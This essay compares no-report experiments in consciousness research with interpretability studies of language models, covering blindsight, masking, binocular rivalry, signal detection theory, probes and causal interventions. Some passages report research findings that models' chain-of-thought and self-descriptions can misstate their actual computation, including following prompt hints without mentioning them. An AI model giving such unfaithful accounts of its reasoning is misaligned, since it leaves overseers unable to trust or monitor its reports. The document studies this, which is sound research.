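# No-report experiments and the gap between what language models represent and what they report

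## Representation, report and the problem of telling them apart

No-report experiments come from the scientific study of consciousness. Researchers usually find out what a person perceives by asking, and the person answers in words or by pressing a key. Preparing the answer also involves brain activity, which is easy to mistake for the activity behind the perception. A no-report experiment avoids this problem by inferring what the person perceives without asking, at least on the trials that matter. People who study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a related problem. A model can write out its reasoning and describe its own workings, but neither text has to match the computation that produced its answer. Both fields need to distinguish representations from reports. A representation is information in the internal state of a brain or model, whether or not anything uses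 or states it. A report is an output that states what the subject perceives, thinks or has concluded.

Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, often leaves a patient with a blind region in the visual field. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, describes what can happen when an experimenter shows a vertical line there. The patient says he saw "nothing", but when asked to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, he correctly says "vertical". Some of these patients can also reliably guess motion and location. The condition is called blindsight. Something in the patient's brain carries information about the line's orientation and guides his guess, but his first report leaves that information out.

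An addition problem illustrates the difference between representation and report. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another, in parallel, worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, while it had to find its own way of doing arithmetic internally.

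The patient's report omits something, whereas the model's report describes a different procedure from the one the researchers found. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) draw a parallel, which they say still needs better documentation, between the model's account of its addition and cases where people invent an interpretation of their own mental processes. One example is "choice blindness", in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make.

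### The contrastive method and the report confound

Much of the research on perception looks for neural correlates of consciousness, the smallest sets of neural events sufficient for a given conscious experience, such as seeing a face. Researchers usually use the contrastive method, which Bachmann (2015), in *On the brain-imaging markers of neural correlates of consciousness*, credits to the psychologist Bernard Baars. They repeatedly show a person an image so faint or brief that the person detects it on only some trials. They then sort the trials by whether the person said "seen" or "unseen", and subtract the brain activity on unseen trials from the activity on seen ones. Because the image is the same on every trial, they attribute the remaining activity to awareness.

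Keeping everything else equal is hard. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (Stockart, Robin and colleagues, 2026) points out that many older experiments hid the image with a mask, a second stimulus shown close to it in time, and changed the mask's timing between the seen and unseen conditions. Part of the difference in brain activity could then come from the display. Newer experiments tend to hold the whole display fixed, but the difference in activity between conditions still mixes awareness with the processes that come before and after it.

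People who are alert or attending to the right spot before the image appears detect more, so the activity behind alertness and attention ends up on the "seen" side of the subtraction. After seeing a face, a person can remember it, categorise it, feel confident about it and decide which key to press, and the activity behind these processes ends up there too. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception from neural correlates of reporting* follows Aru and colleagues in calling the first kind of activity "prerequisites", which are necessary for conscious perception but not sufficient for it, and the second kind "consequences", which follow from conscious perception but are not necessary for it.

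Timing can help to sort them. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* describes an experiment that varied what participants expected to see. An early electrical signal, about 100 milliseconds after the image, differed between seen and unseen trials only when participants had no expectation of the image. A late signal, the P300, varied with awareness only when participants had to put the image into working memory. A signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds varied with awareness in every condition, which makes it the best candidate of the three for a true correlate. This inference assumes that people had the same experience under quite different conditions, which nobody can check directly.

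Preparing, making and remembering a report are among the processes that follow awareness. The report confound occurs when these processes cause a difference between conditions and researchers mistake it for the state they are studying. In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, Block gives the example of seeing a face. Researchers normally know that someone sees the face only because the person says so, and to say so the person must judge what the image is, hold the judgement in memory and choose a response. Asking for a key press on every trial, seen or unseen, does not remove the confound, because a person who saw nothing has no face to remember or categorise, as Cohen, Dembski and colleagues explain in *Neural signatures of visual awareness independent of postperceptual processing* (2024). In their experiment, a much-discussed late brain signal, the P3b, appeared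 when participants reported and disappeared when they did not. *No-Report Paradigms* (2015) argues that the demand for reports had biased the search for neural correlates for decades.

More awkwardly, reporting may change the perception itself. In *Does report modality modulate psychophysical sensitivity?*, Hulme, Roulston and Overgaard revisit a 1993 study by Anthony Marcel, whose observers reported a faint light in three ways at once. Their sensitivity, meaning how well they told the light from its absence, was 0.91 for eye blinks, 0.85 for finger presses and only 0.18 for speech. If these differences are real, what people detect depends partly on how they report it. But Marcel published no statistical tests of the differences. The three compared hand and eye reports in nine observers and found weak evidence, about two to one, in favour of no difference, which leaves the question open.

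### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores become probabilities for the next token. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this for each token in the reply.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes what happens within a round. At each token position the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads and updates it. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. The computation happens between there and the top, where multiplying the vector by one fixed matrix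 gives the scores for the next token. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a single sentence produces many activations.

Layers can also draw on activations at earlier positions in the text, but, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, information never passes from a later layer to an earlier one inside the network. If a late layer works out that a number is 17, the model has to write the 17 down to get it back to the early layers, where a long new calculation could start from it. The written token then enters the first layer like any other input.

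This is why it helps a model to write reasoning text before its final answer. The text is called the chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it.

### Three kinds of model report

A model can report on a sum in several ways. If it outputs "95", that is a final answer. If it first writes that 6 and 9 make 15 and that it carries the 1, that text is a chain of thought. If someone asks afterwards how it did the sum, and it writes that it carried the 1, that is a description of its own state or process. The words about carrying may be identical in the last two cases, but only words that come before the answer can help to produce it.

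A final answer can differ from what the model internally represents as correct, and a chain of thought can differ from the computation that led to the answer. Researchers have set stricter tests for self-descriptions. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, which the account of carrying the 1 is not. Changing the internal state must change the report. The model must not have simply inferred the state from text it had already written. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state and not from a direct translation of the state into words.

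Models' self-descriptions also have a problem much like the human report confound. *Don't Ask* (2026) examined models' numeric ratings of their own internal states. Artificially pushing a state in an emotional direction moved the rating as expected, so the ratings carried some information. But a rating often tracked the internal signal for another concept more closely than the signal for the concept being rated, and asking for the rating disturbed the states being measured. This resembles the possibility Marcel raised for human perception, but the evidence for it is stronger.

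Researchers can also identify a model's state from what it does next rather than from what it reports. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares the two approaches. In smaller models, telling the model a rate affected only the estimate it reported, while showing it a record affected only its later behavior, so a researcher's description of these models would depend on which measure they used. In larger models, the two measures agreed more closely.

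### A chain of thought is also working memory

The no-report approach assumes that participants go on seeing when the experimenter stops asking for a key press, because the key press comes at the end of a perception. This assumption fails for a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory, since a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar view from Levy and colleagues, who call it an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader.

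A model writing a chain of thought is perhaps more like a person doing long division on paper than a person pressing a key. Without the paper, we lose the record of the person's working, but the person may also get the wrong answer. Similarly, if a model answers correctly with a chain of thought and wrongly without one, the comparison doesn't separate the loss of a report from the loss of a place to store intermediate results. An experimenter who wants to remove only the report has to find a way to leave the computation unchanged.

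How serious this is depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to reason in writing from tasks on which it only tends to. On an easy question, the written reasoning may be closer to commentary, and removing it may not hurt performance. On a hard question, the model must rely on some of the text to reach its answer. Even then, the text can omit relevant reasoning that stays in the activations, and several studies have found models following a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

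### Decoding a state and showing that the model uses it

If a model's reports are unreliable, researchers can try to read its activations directly. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen property from activations. To build one for truth, researchers might run a model on a thousand true and false sentences, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to tell which activations came from true sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and checks whether it exceeds a cut-off. If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the property is decodable at that layer.

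Decoding a property from a model's activations does not prove that the model represents or uses it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a probe can succeed by picking up something correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A powerful enough probe can even fit noise, and later layers may never use what the probe found. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy while reading different directions in the activations, so accuracy alone cannot show which direction, if any, the model relies on. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can also miss information that is present in a form it cannot read.

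Causal use, the stronger finding, means that changing a representation changes the behaviour said to depend on it. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answers "Austin". Anthropic found an internal representation of Texas as an intermediate step, replaced it with one of California, and got "Sacramento". Researchers can also delete information instead of replacing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method, amnesic probing, which removed the information a probe had identified and then measured the model's behaviour. A probe's performance turned out to be a poor guide to how much the information mattered for the task.

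A language model can use a representation for some tasks and not for others. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced an internal representation of "Spanish" with one of "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

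Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its answer. When Claude explained how it took the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal signs of the intermediate step. When Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, the researchers found no sign that it had. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which the relevant information passes from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, in which it bypasses the chain of thought. Unfaithful reasoning can still look plausible. One check is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

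Hidden reasoning is intermediate computation that affects a model's output but does not appear in its text. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers "8" without writing "spider". Anthropic researchers found a representation of "spider" inside the model, and when they replaced it with one of "ant", the answer changed to "6". Claude isn't being deceptive by leaving out "spider", since it was only asked for a number. Because reasoning can be hidden, a chain of thought can leave out steps that mattered even if the model really took every step it includes.

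### Access and experience

Showing that a model represents something does not by itself show that the model is aware of it, and "aware" has at least two meanings. Block calls a state access-conscious when its content is ready for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Block gives an example of how the two might separate. You are deep in conversation while a pneumatic drill runs outside the window, and at noon you notice that the noise has been going on for some time. On his account, you experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. Dehaene and Naccache would not accept this separation. In the theory they defend, information becomes conscious by entering a "global workspace" that shares it across the brain, and there is nothing further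 to explain.

The experiments on models concern access. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* treats access as purely functional and takes no position on experience. Swapping "spider" for "ant" could not settle whether the model feels anything. Access is a demanding standard. Block does not count the blindsight patient's correct guess as access, because the patient cannot use the line's orientation as a premise in his reasoning. By the same standard, if information sways a model's answer to one forced choice but the model can neither state it nor reason from it, the information is represented but not accessible.

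## Experiments on people that remove the report

Experimenters who stop asking for reports need another way to find out what a person perceives. Most no-report experiments use an indicator of perception that people produce without being asked, such as a reflexive eye movement. Researchers first check the indicator on trials where people also report what they see. If the indicator and the reports agree often enough, the researchers drop the reports and rely on the indicator.

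Researchers can check the indicator against reports only while people are reporting, but they then use it in experiments without reports. If reporting changes how the eyes move or what people perceive, the agreement may not carry over.

### Eye movements during binocular rivalry

Binocular rivalry suits this method well. When a person's two eyes receive incompatible images, say a face in one and a taco in the other, the person usually sees one image for several seconds and then the other, rather than a blend. The images themselves don't change, so brain activity that alternates along with perception can't come from a change in them. Brain-imaging studies in which people reported each switch found activity in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. According to the review *The No-Report Paradigm*, researchers took this to mean that higher-order processes are essential for conscious experience.

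Frässle and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2014. They showed one eye a striped pattern drifting left and the other a pattern drifting right. Eyes reflexively follow a moving pattern slowly and then jump back (optokinetic nystagmus), and during rivalry the slow movement follows the direction the person currently perceives. When people also pressed buttons to report what they saw, the direction of the slow movement reliably predicted the direction they reported. The researchers also measured pupil size, giving the two eyes images of different brightness so that the pupil varied with the brightness of the image the person was seeing.

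The researchers then used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, to compare brain activity during rivalry when people pressed buttons and when they only watched. In each case they subtracted the activity during a "replay", in which the display itself switched between the images. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, rivalry-related activity in the frontal cortex almost vanished when people only watched. Frässle and colleagues concluded that this activity came from reporting or introspection and did not drive the switches in perception.

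People also see the images alternate during a replay, so the subtraction should cancel any activity that goes with seeing one image or the other. It leaves activity specific to rivalry, such as whatever starts a switch. That activity nearly disappeared, but this is little evidence about whether the frontal cortex represents the image a person is seeing. People who no longer have to report may well also attend less, and *Perceptual Rivalry* notes that rivalry alternates more slowly when people attend to it less.

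The indicators also have problems. Hesse and Tsao (2020) point out in *A new no-report paradigm* that pupil size also varies with arousal, surprise and attention, and *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability* found that the pupil's response to a switch mixes signals of perception with signals of action. When the images are pictures of objects, the eye-following reflex creates a physical difference between them, because the image that the eyes follow stays nearly still on the retina while the other one slides across it. More worryingly, the reflex persists in monkeys under low doses of ketamine that diminish their conscious perception, so an indicator that matches an alert person's reports very well can apparently persist when there is much less perception.

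Hesse and Tsao replaced the reflex with a small task. They put a spot at a different place in each eye's image and had viewers follow the spot with their eyes as it jumped around. A viewer who sees only the face will generally see only the face's spot, and look there. Six people did this while pressing buttons to report which image they saw, and their gaze matched their report on 93% of trials on average (range 86% to 98%). Hesse and Tsao then gave the task to two monkeys who had never learned to report what they saw, and recorded from single neurons in two "face patches", regions of the temporal lobe where most cells respond more strongly to faces than to other objects.

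The researchers first selected cells that responded differently to a face and an object when the monkey saw only one of them. When the monkey's perception switched during rivalry, 57% of the 348 cells in one patch, and 73% of the 210 cells in a patch further along the visual hierarchy, changed their firing in the same direction as when the images were shown alone. For most cells, this still held when the researchers swapped the images' colours and the eyes that received them. So these neurons follow perception even in animals with no training in reporting it. An earlier study, in which monkeys released a lever to report what they saw, found a share of 90%, but it recorded from a less specific area and used different images, so the difference may not be due to reporting.

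More surprisingly, the cells also carried information about the image the monkey did not see. Hesse and Tsao kept the perceived image the same and switched the suppressed one between two alternatives. A linear classifier identified the suppressed image from the cells' activity on 74% of trials, compared with 88% for the perceived image. Largely the same cells carried information about both. Blends of the two images seem unlikely to explain this result. The cells did respond less distinctly during rivalry than to a single image, but half-and-half blends would have had to occur on 50% to 70% of trials to account for that, and the human participants saw no blend on most trials. If monkeys see rivalry roughly as people do, a classifier can decode an image from a brain area closely tied to perception while the animal isn't seeing it.

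*Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, a more recent study, recorded from single neurons in people during rivalry but still had them report what they saw. A classifier trained on neurons in a region that responds to objects signalled the coming percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient pressed the button, in three electrode arrays but not in a fourth. The long lead makes it unlikely that the movement itself produced the signal. But the patients knew throughout that they would have to press, so preparing a report could still have contributed.

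### Asking people only afterwards

Another approach is to wait until people finish a task before asking what they saw. People who are busy with a task often miss things in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Pitts, Shafto and colleagues studied this in a series of experiments in the early 2010s. A person works on a demanding visual task while an unexpected shape or face appears in the same display. The experimenter waits until after a long run of trials to ask whether the person noticed it. The question alerts people to the shape or face, so they usually see it in the next run, although they still don't have to respond to it. In the last run, they have to respond to it.

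Comparing people who noticed the shape with people who didn't identifies activity related to noticing. Comparing the last two runs identifies activity related to the task, since people see the shape in both. Cohen and colleagues cite these experiments among the evidence that the P3b reflects the task. The P3b is a positive voltage over the top and back of the head, recorded with scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) about 300 to 500 milliseconds after an image appears. Shafto and Pitts proposed an earlier wave, the N170, as a correlate of consciously seeing a face.

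These designs remove the report from the critical trials, but they rely on participants' memory. Someone who saw the shape briefly and then forgot it will be counted as not having seen it. The designs also work only once per person.

### The P3b with and without a report

If the P3b marks conscious perception, it should differ between seen and unseen images whether or not people have to report what they saw. Cohen, Ortego, Kyroudis and Pitts tested this in 2020 by showing visible and masked images, both when people had to report them and when they did not. The P3b disappeared when there was no report. But this design shares the weakness of older masking experiments, because the display also differs between seen and unseen images.

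Cohen and colleagues designed their 2024 follow-up to address this problem. A face appeared for about 8 milliseconds, and a mask followed 17, 33, 50, 67 or 83 milliseconds after the face's onset. Although the delay grew in even steps, perception jumped in the middle of the range. When people reported what they saw, they said they had seen the face on 1%, 4%, 58%, 89% and 95% of trials, respectively. A brain signal that grows about evenly with the delay probably tracks the display. A signal that stays flat, jumps in the middle and goes flat again tracks perception, or at least something that jumps at the same point.

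In the other half of the experiment, the same people saw the same kinds of display but only had to press a button for an occasional green ring, which could appear with or without a face inside it. The task had to keep them engaged without being so hard that they failed to notice the faces. The researchers used 15 people to choose electrodes and time windows and then tested 25 others.

Only one signal passed all four criteria the researchers had set in advance, a negative wave toward the front and centre of the head at 250 to 290 milliseconds, which they call the N2. An early wave at 100 to 140 milliseconds grew gradually with the delay, with or without a report. The P3b jumped at about the same delay as perception did when people reported, but never rose significantly above zero when they did not. The N170 failed because it grew between the two shortest delays, when people saw almost nothing.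 With faces, the N170 is hard to distinguish from another candidate, the visual awareness negativity, so the researchers treated the two together.

Cohen and colleagues also tested what could still be decoded without a report by training classifiers to distinguish trials with a face from trials with only a mask. They trained each classifier on brain activity at one moment and tested it on every other moment. When people reported, a classifier trained at one late moment also worked at other late moments, so the brain was holding a fairly stable pattern from about 300 milliseconds on. This stability is another proposed signature of consciousness. Without a report, the face remained decodable only when training and testing used nearly the same moment, so the pattern carrying the information kept changing. Between roughly 100 and 250 milliseconds, the classifiers could detect even the faces shown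 at the 33-millisecond delay, which people almost never saw.

The case for the N2 has an odd gap, because the signal matched the reports people gave in the report condition only when it was measured in the no-report condition. Cohen and colleagues think the much larger P3b masked it when people reported. When they split participants by the size of their P3b, those with a small P3b showed some hints of the expected pattern. Their explanation is plausible, but they thought of the test after seeing the data. Their argument also assumes that people saw the faces equally often in both halves of the experiment, which they say they cannot verify.

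### All-or-none responses to faint sounds

As a sound gets louder, the average brain response to it can grow because the response on every trial grows a little, or because each trial produces either a full response or none and full responses become more common. The averages can look the same in both cases, so *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* (Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues, 2021) examined how much the response varied between trials. If responses are all-or-none, the variation should peak near the threshold of hearing, where some trials produce a full response and others produce none.

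Twenty people heard vowels in continuous noise at five levels around that threshold. In one session they identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In the other they heard the same sounds but did unrelated tasks. In the session with reports, the peak in variation appeared from about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound. The researchers then fitted a model of all-or-none responses to the brain data and used it to predict whether people would say they had heard the sound on each trial. The model scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, without being given anyone's answers.

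When people had no task on the sounds, the P300, the broader late wave to which the P3b belongs, disappeared, but other late activity continued until about 700 milliseconds. This activity had a different distribution over the scalp and still showed the peak in variation, though at slightly louder levels, as expected when people aren't listening for the sounds. A classifier trained on the reporting session captured nearly all of the late activity in the passive session, while one trained on the passive session captured only part of the late activity in the reporting session. Sergent and colleagues infer that a task adds decision processes to activity that occurs without one. They call the core network a "global playground", which becomes a global workspace when there is a task.

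They also checked their indicator inside the passive session, which partly fixes the weakness in the recipe. They occasionally asked people what was on their mind. People answered "the sound" 19% of the time, and brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the preceding sound predicted whether they would. These answers are reports, but the questions were rare and unpredictable, so people had little reason to prepare an answer for every sound. Seven other people who did only the passive session showed the same activity, so practice at reporting doesn't explain it. A harder problem is that having a sound on your mind two or three seconds later is not quite the same as having heard it.

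It isn't clear how far the result generalises. Cohen and colleagues looked for the same peak in variation in their masked-face data and found slight signs of it when people gave no report and none when they did. Their experiment used a different sense and a different way of making the stimulus hard to perceive, and either could explain the different result.

### Inferring unreported perception from the eyes

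In rivalry experiments, researchers track two competing images. Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, wanted an indicator for the simpler case in which a person either sees a faint image or misses it. They showed a face for 50 milliseconds, faint enough that each person saw it about half the time. Whether people were supposed to report a face depended on its position. In one session, for example, people reported faces in the four quadrants of the screen and ignored faces near the centre.

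On trials when people said they had seen a face, their pupils widened, they blinked more, and they made fewer microsaccades, the tiny jumps that eyes make while looking at one point. A machine-learning classifier used these measures to sort the unreported faces into perceived and not perceived. The researchers tested 65 people with EEG and 65 with fMRI this way, along with other groups who reported on every trial.

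In the EEG data, the visual awareness negativity, which occurred at 175 to 225 milliseconds in this study, was larger for perceived faces and about the same size with and without a report. Later waves, including the P3, were larger when people reported. The fMRI data showed a similar pattern more slowly, since blood flow lags behind neural activity by seconds. Three seconds after a perceived face, activity had risen in both conditions in the visual cortex, the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain) and several frontal and parietal regions. By six seconds, most of the frontal and parietal increase persisted only when people had reported.

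The results from the unreported condition all depend on the classifier, and one of the researchers' own checks raises doubts about it. They ran it on the intervals between faces, when there was nothing to see but the fixation point. It still labelled some intervals "perceived", and activity rose during those intervals in many of the same regions, including the thalamus and parts of the frontal cortex. Kronemer and colleagues suggest that people may have become aware of something else then, such as a thought or a sound. It is at least as plausible that the classifier partly detects arousal. However, the faces produced more activity than the intervals in visual and detection areas. When the researchers removed the activity associated with each eye measure, the network shrank somewhat but kept its frontal and parietal parts.

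### A test of two theories with irrelevant images

By this time the argument over reports had become part of a larger argument between theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache defend, gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the ability of a network of neurons to influence itself, and places that network mainly towards the back of the brain. The Cogitate consortium got supporters of both theories to agree in advance on what would count against each, and had neutral teams handle the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

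The teams scanned 120 of the 256 participants with fMRI, measured magnetic brain signals from outside the head in 102 (magnetoencephalography, or MEG), and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of 34 epilepsy patients. Participants watched faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block they looked for two particular images. Some blocks used targets such as a face and an object, which made the letters irrelevant, while other blocks made the letters relevant and the faces irrelevant. The direction an image faced was never relevant to the task.

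The design has no measure of whether a person saw the image on each trial. The researchers could assume people saw the images because they were clear and stayed on the screen long enough. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test supported this assumption for the irrelevant images.

Ferrante and colleagues looked for information that didn't depend on the task by training classifiers on images that were irrelevant to the task and testing them on relevant ones. Using data from the implanted electrodes, the classifiers distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy at the back of the brain, for about as long as the image lasted. In the prefrontal cortex, accuracy was about 70%, for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The classifiers could tell which way a face was pointing with about 95% accuracy from the electrodes at the back, but not from the prefrontal ones. With prefrontal MEG data,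 accuracy for face direction was 35%, where chance is 33%, and even that could be signal leaking from further back. Ferrante and colleagues also found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person was looking at.

Global workspace theory also predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappears, because the person's experience changes at that moment. Many of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when the image appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end. Ten electrodes elsewhere did show both bursts, so the method could detect the pattern. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the brain, which did not appear. The evidence for this second failure is weaker, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the researchers needed to look.

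Since everyone saw every image, the experiment can't separate being aware of an image from processing it without awareness. The brief prefrontal signal for faces might occur for unseen faces too. The negative results are harder to dismiss, because people plainly saw which way the faces were pointing, yet there was no clear trace of it in the prefrontal cortex.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* agrees that neither theory's central prediction fully held up, but considers the lesson about measurement more important than the lesson about the theories. Other researchers can now access the consortium's combined MEG and EEG recordings through *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception*. The human data lack recordings from single neurons, which animal studies can supply. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*,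 Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe how to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice.

### How much frontal activity survives

Much of the frontal activity in older experiments seems to have come from the report. In Frässle and colleagues' experiment, most of it disappeared when people stopped pressing buttons. Kronemer and colleagues found that it faded sooner without a report, and in Sergent and colleagues' data the supplementary motor area, a frontal region involved in planning movements, was active only when there was a task. The P3b is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because it is a voltage on the scalp, largest towards the back of the head, and its disappearance doesn't mean that frontal activity has stopped.

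Some frontal activity remains when the report is removed. Besides the early increases in Kronemer and colleagues' scans and the brief category signal in the Cogitate data, Sergent and colleagues found sustained activity in the inferior frontal cortex during passive listening, although they warn that it may be spillover from the temporal lobe. Hesse and Tsao mention a parallel study that used the eye-following reflex in monkeys and found prefrontal activity that changed with perception. Frässle and colleagues found that frontal activity almost disappeared, but unlike the others, they had subtracted the activity measured during replay. The frontal cortex could therefore contribute little to starting a switch and still carry some information about what the person sees afterwards.

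Recording alone can't show whether perception depends on that activity. *An active role of inferior frontal cortex* (2021) describes an experiment that used magnetic pulses to disrupt this region while people viewed ambiguous images. Their conscious experience then took longer to update in response to the conflict, so the region seems to have some influence on perception. But a region could help resolve an ambiguity without holding the details of what the person ends up seeing. Ferrante and colleagues raise the possibility that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only some contents, such as abstract categories.

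The studies disagree more sharply about timing. Kronemer and colleagues place the report-independent signal at around 200 milliseconds and find that the wave near 300 depends on reporting. Cohen and colleagues reject the earlier wave because it grew for faces that nobody saw. They favour the N2, at 250 to 290 milliseconds, which is close to the wave that Kronemer and colleagues attributed to reporting. Sergent and colleagues see activity that starts at about the same time as the N2 but lasts about 400 milliseconds, whereas Cohen and colleagues found no stable pattern. Each group used a different stimulus and a different indicator of what people perceived without asking them, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from the indicators rather than the brain.

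## Masking and the measurement of what observers detect without reporting

Unlike no-report experiments, an older line of research involves asking people whether they saw an image and working out what their answers show about their perception. A person who says "I saw nothing" may have taken in no information about the image, may have taken in information without experiencing the image, or may have had a faint impression and decided that it didn't count as seeing. Because the answer is the same in all three cases, researchers need other measurements to tell them apart.

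### How a mask hides an image

In backward masking, an experimenter flashes a target, such as a word, for a few hundredths of a second and then shows a mask at or near the same place. The mask makes the target harder to perceive. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* distinguishes pattern masking, in which the mask's contours lie on top of the target's, from metacontrast, in which the mask's contours fit closely around the target without overlapping it.

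Whether people see a masked target depends heavily on the delay between the start of the target and the start of the mask. According to Michel (2017), in *Methodological Artefacts in Consciousness Science*, people tend to see the target on some trials and miss it on others when the delay is around 50 milliseconds, although the display is the same. According to *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception*, metacontrast masking is weak when target and mask start together, strongest when the mask follows by about 20 to 80 milliseconds, and weak again beyond 150, so a graph of accuracy against delay is U-shaped. The low point shifts with the feature people have to judge, and other researchers put it nearer 100 milliseconds in daylight.

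Researchers disagree about how masking works. An older theory holds that the brain's quick response to the start of the mask overtakes and suppresses its slower, sustained response to the target. *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry* rejects this theory and argues that signals must also travel back from higher visual areas to lower ones. In accounts of this kind, the lower areas are already responding to the mask when the returning signals arrive.

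### Priming by images that people deny seeing

A masked image can still influence what a person does next, an effect known as priming. In a 1998 experiment, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues asked people to press one key if a number (the target) was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each target, they flashed a string of random letters, then another number (the prime) for 43 milliseconds, then more random letters. People responded about 24 milliseconds faster when the prime and the target were on the same side of 5. In separate tests, they could not reliably say whether a prime was present or tell a prime from a nonsense string.

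The brain must have processed the prime far enough to connect it with being above or below 5, or at least with a key. The link to a key is less impressive because it could have come from practice. The same few numbers served as primes and as targets, so people had plenty of practice pressing a particular key for each.

Priming can also show how far a masked image is processed. In *Unconscious Color Priming Occurs at Stimulus- Not Percept-Dependent Levels of Processing*, Breitmeyer, Ro and Singhal found that a masked white prime acted more like a green one than a blue one. They concluded that such priming depends on the physical make-up of the light rather than the colour a person would see.

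All of this relies on people being unable to detect the primes, but a short test can easily miss a weak ability to detect them. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, cites a pooled analysis of 67 experiments on unconscious learning, none of which had found significant awareness of what people had learned. Together, the experiments showed small but clear awareness. The average test had a statistical power of about 0.2, so it had roughly a one in five chance of detecting awareness that was present.

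### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability to distinguish a target from a blank screen from their willingness to say "seen". It assumes that every trial, even a blank one, produces an internal signal whose strength varies randomly, and that a target raises the average strength. The observer sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and says "seen" whenever the signal exceeds it. By chance, the signal will exceed the criterion on some blank trials and fall short of it on some target trials.

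Two proportions are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate, H, is the share of target trials on which the observer says "seen", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of blank trials on which the observer says it. Sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c, are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z is the inverse normal function. It converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. A d′ of 0 means that the observer can't tell targets from blanks. c is positive when the observer is reluctant to say "seen" and negative when the observer says it readily.

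Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 trials with a faint light and 100 without. Ana says "seen" on 84 of the light trials and 16 of the blank ones. Her z scores are about 1 and −1, so her d′ is 2 and her c is 0. Ben says "seen" on 50 of the light trials and only 2 of the blank ones. His z scores are 0 and about −2, so his d′ is also 2, but his c is 1. Ben tells light from dark as well as Ana does, but an experimenter who counted only the "seen" answers would conclude that he had worse eyesight. The same arithmetic works for anything that gives yes-or-no answers, including a language model.

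Small penalties can shift an observer's criterion. In *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025) had people look for a square in a rapid stream of textures. In some blocks people heard an unpleasant tone and lost a little money for each miss, and in others for each false alarm. Their average criterion (c) rose from −0.30 when misses were penalized to 0.73 when false alarms were, while their sensitivity (d′) changed much less, from 2.12 to 2.39. The penalties still shifted answers in a second experiment, where people used a popular four-step scale from "no experience" to "a clear experience" and were told to answer only from what they experienced.

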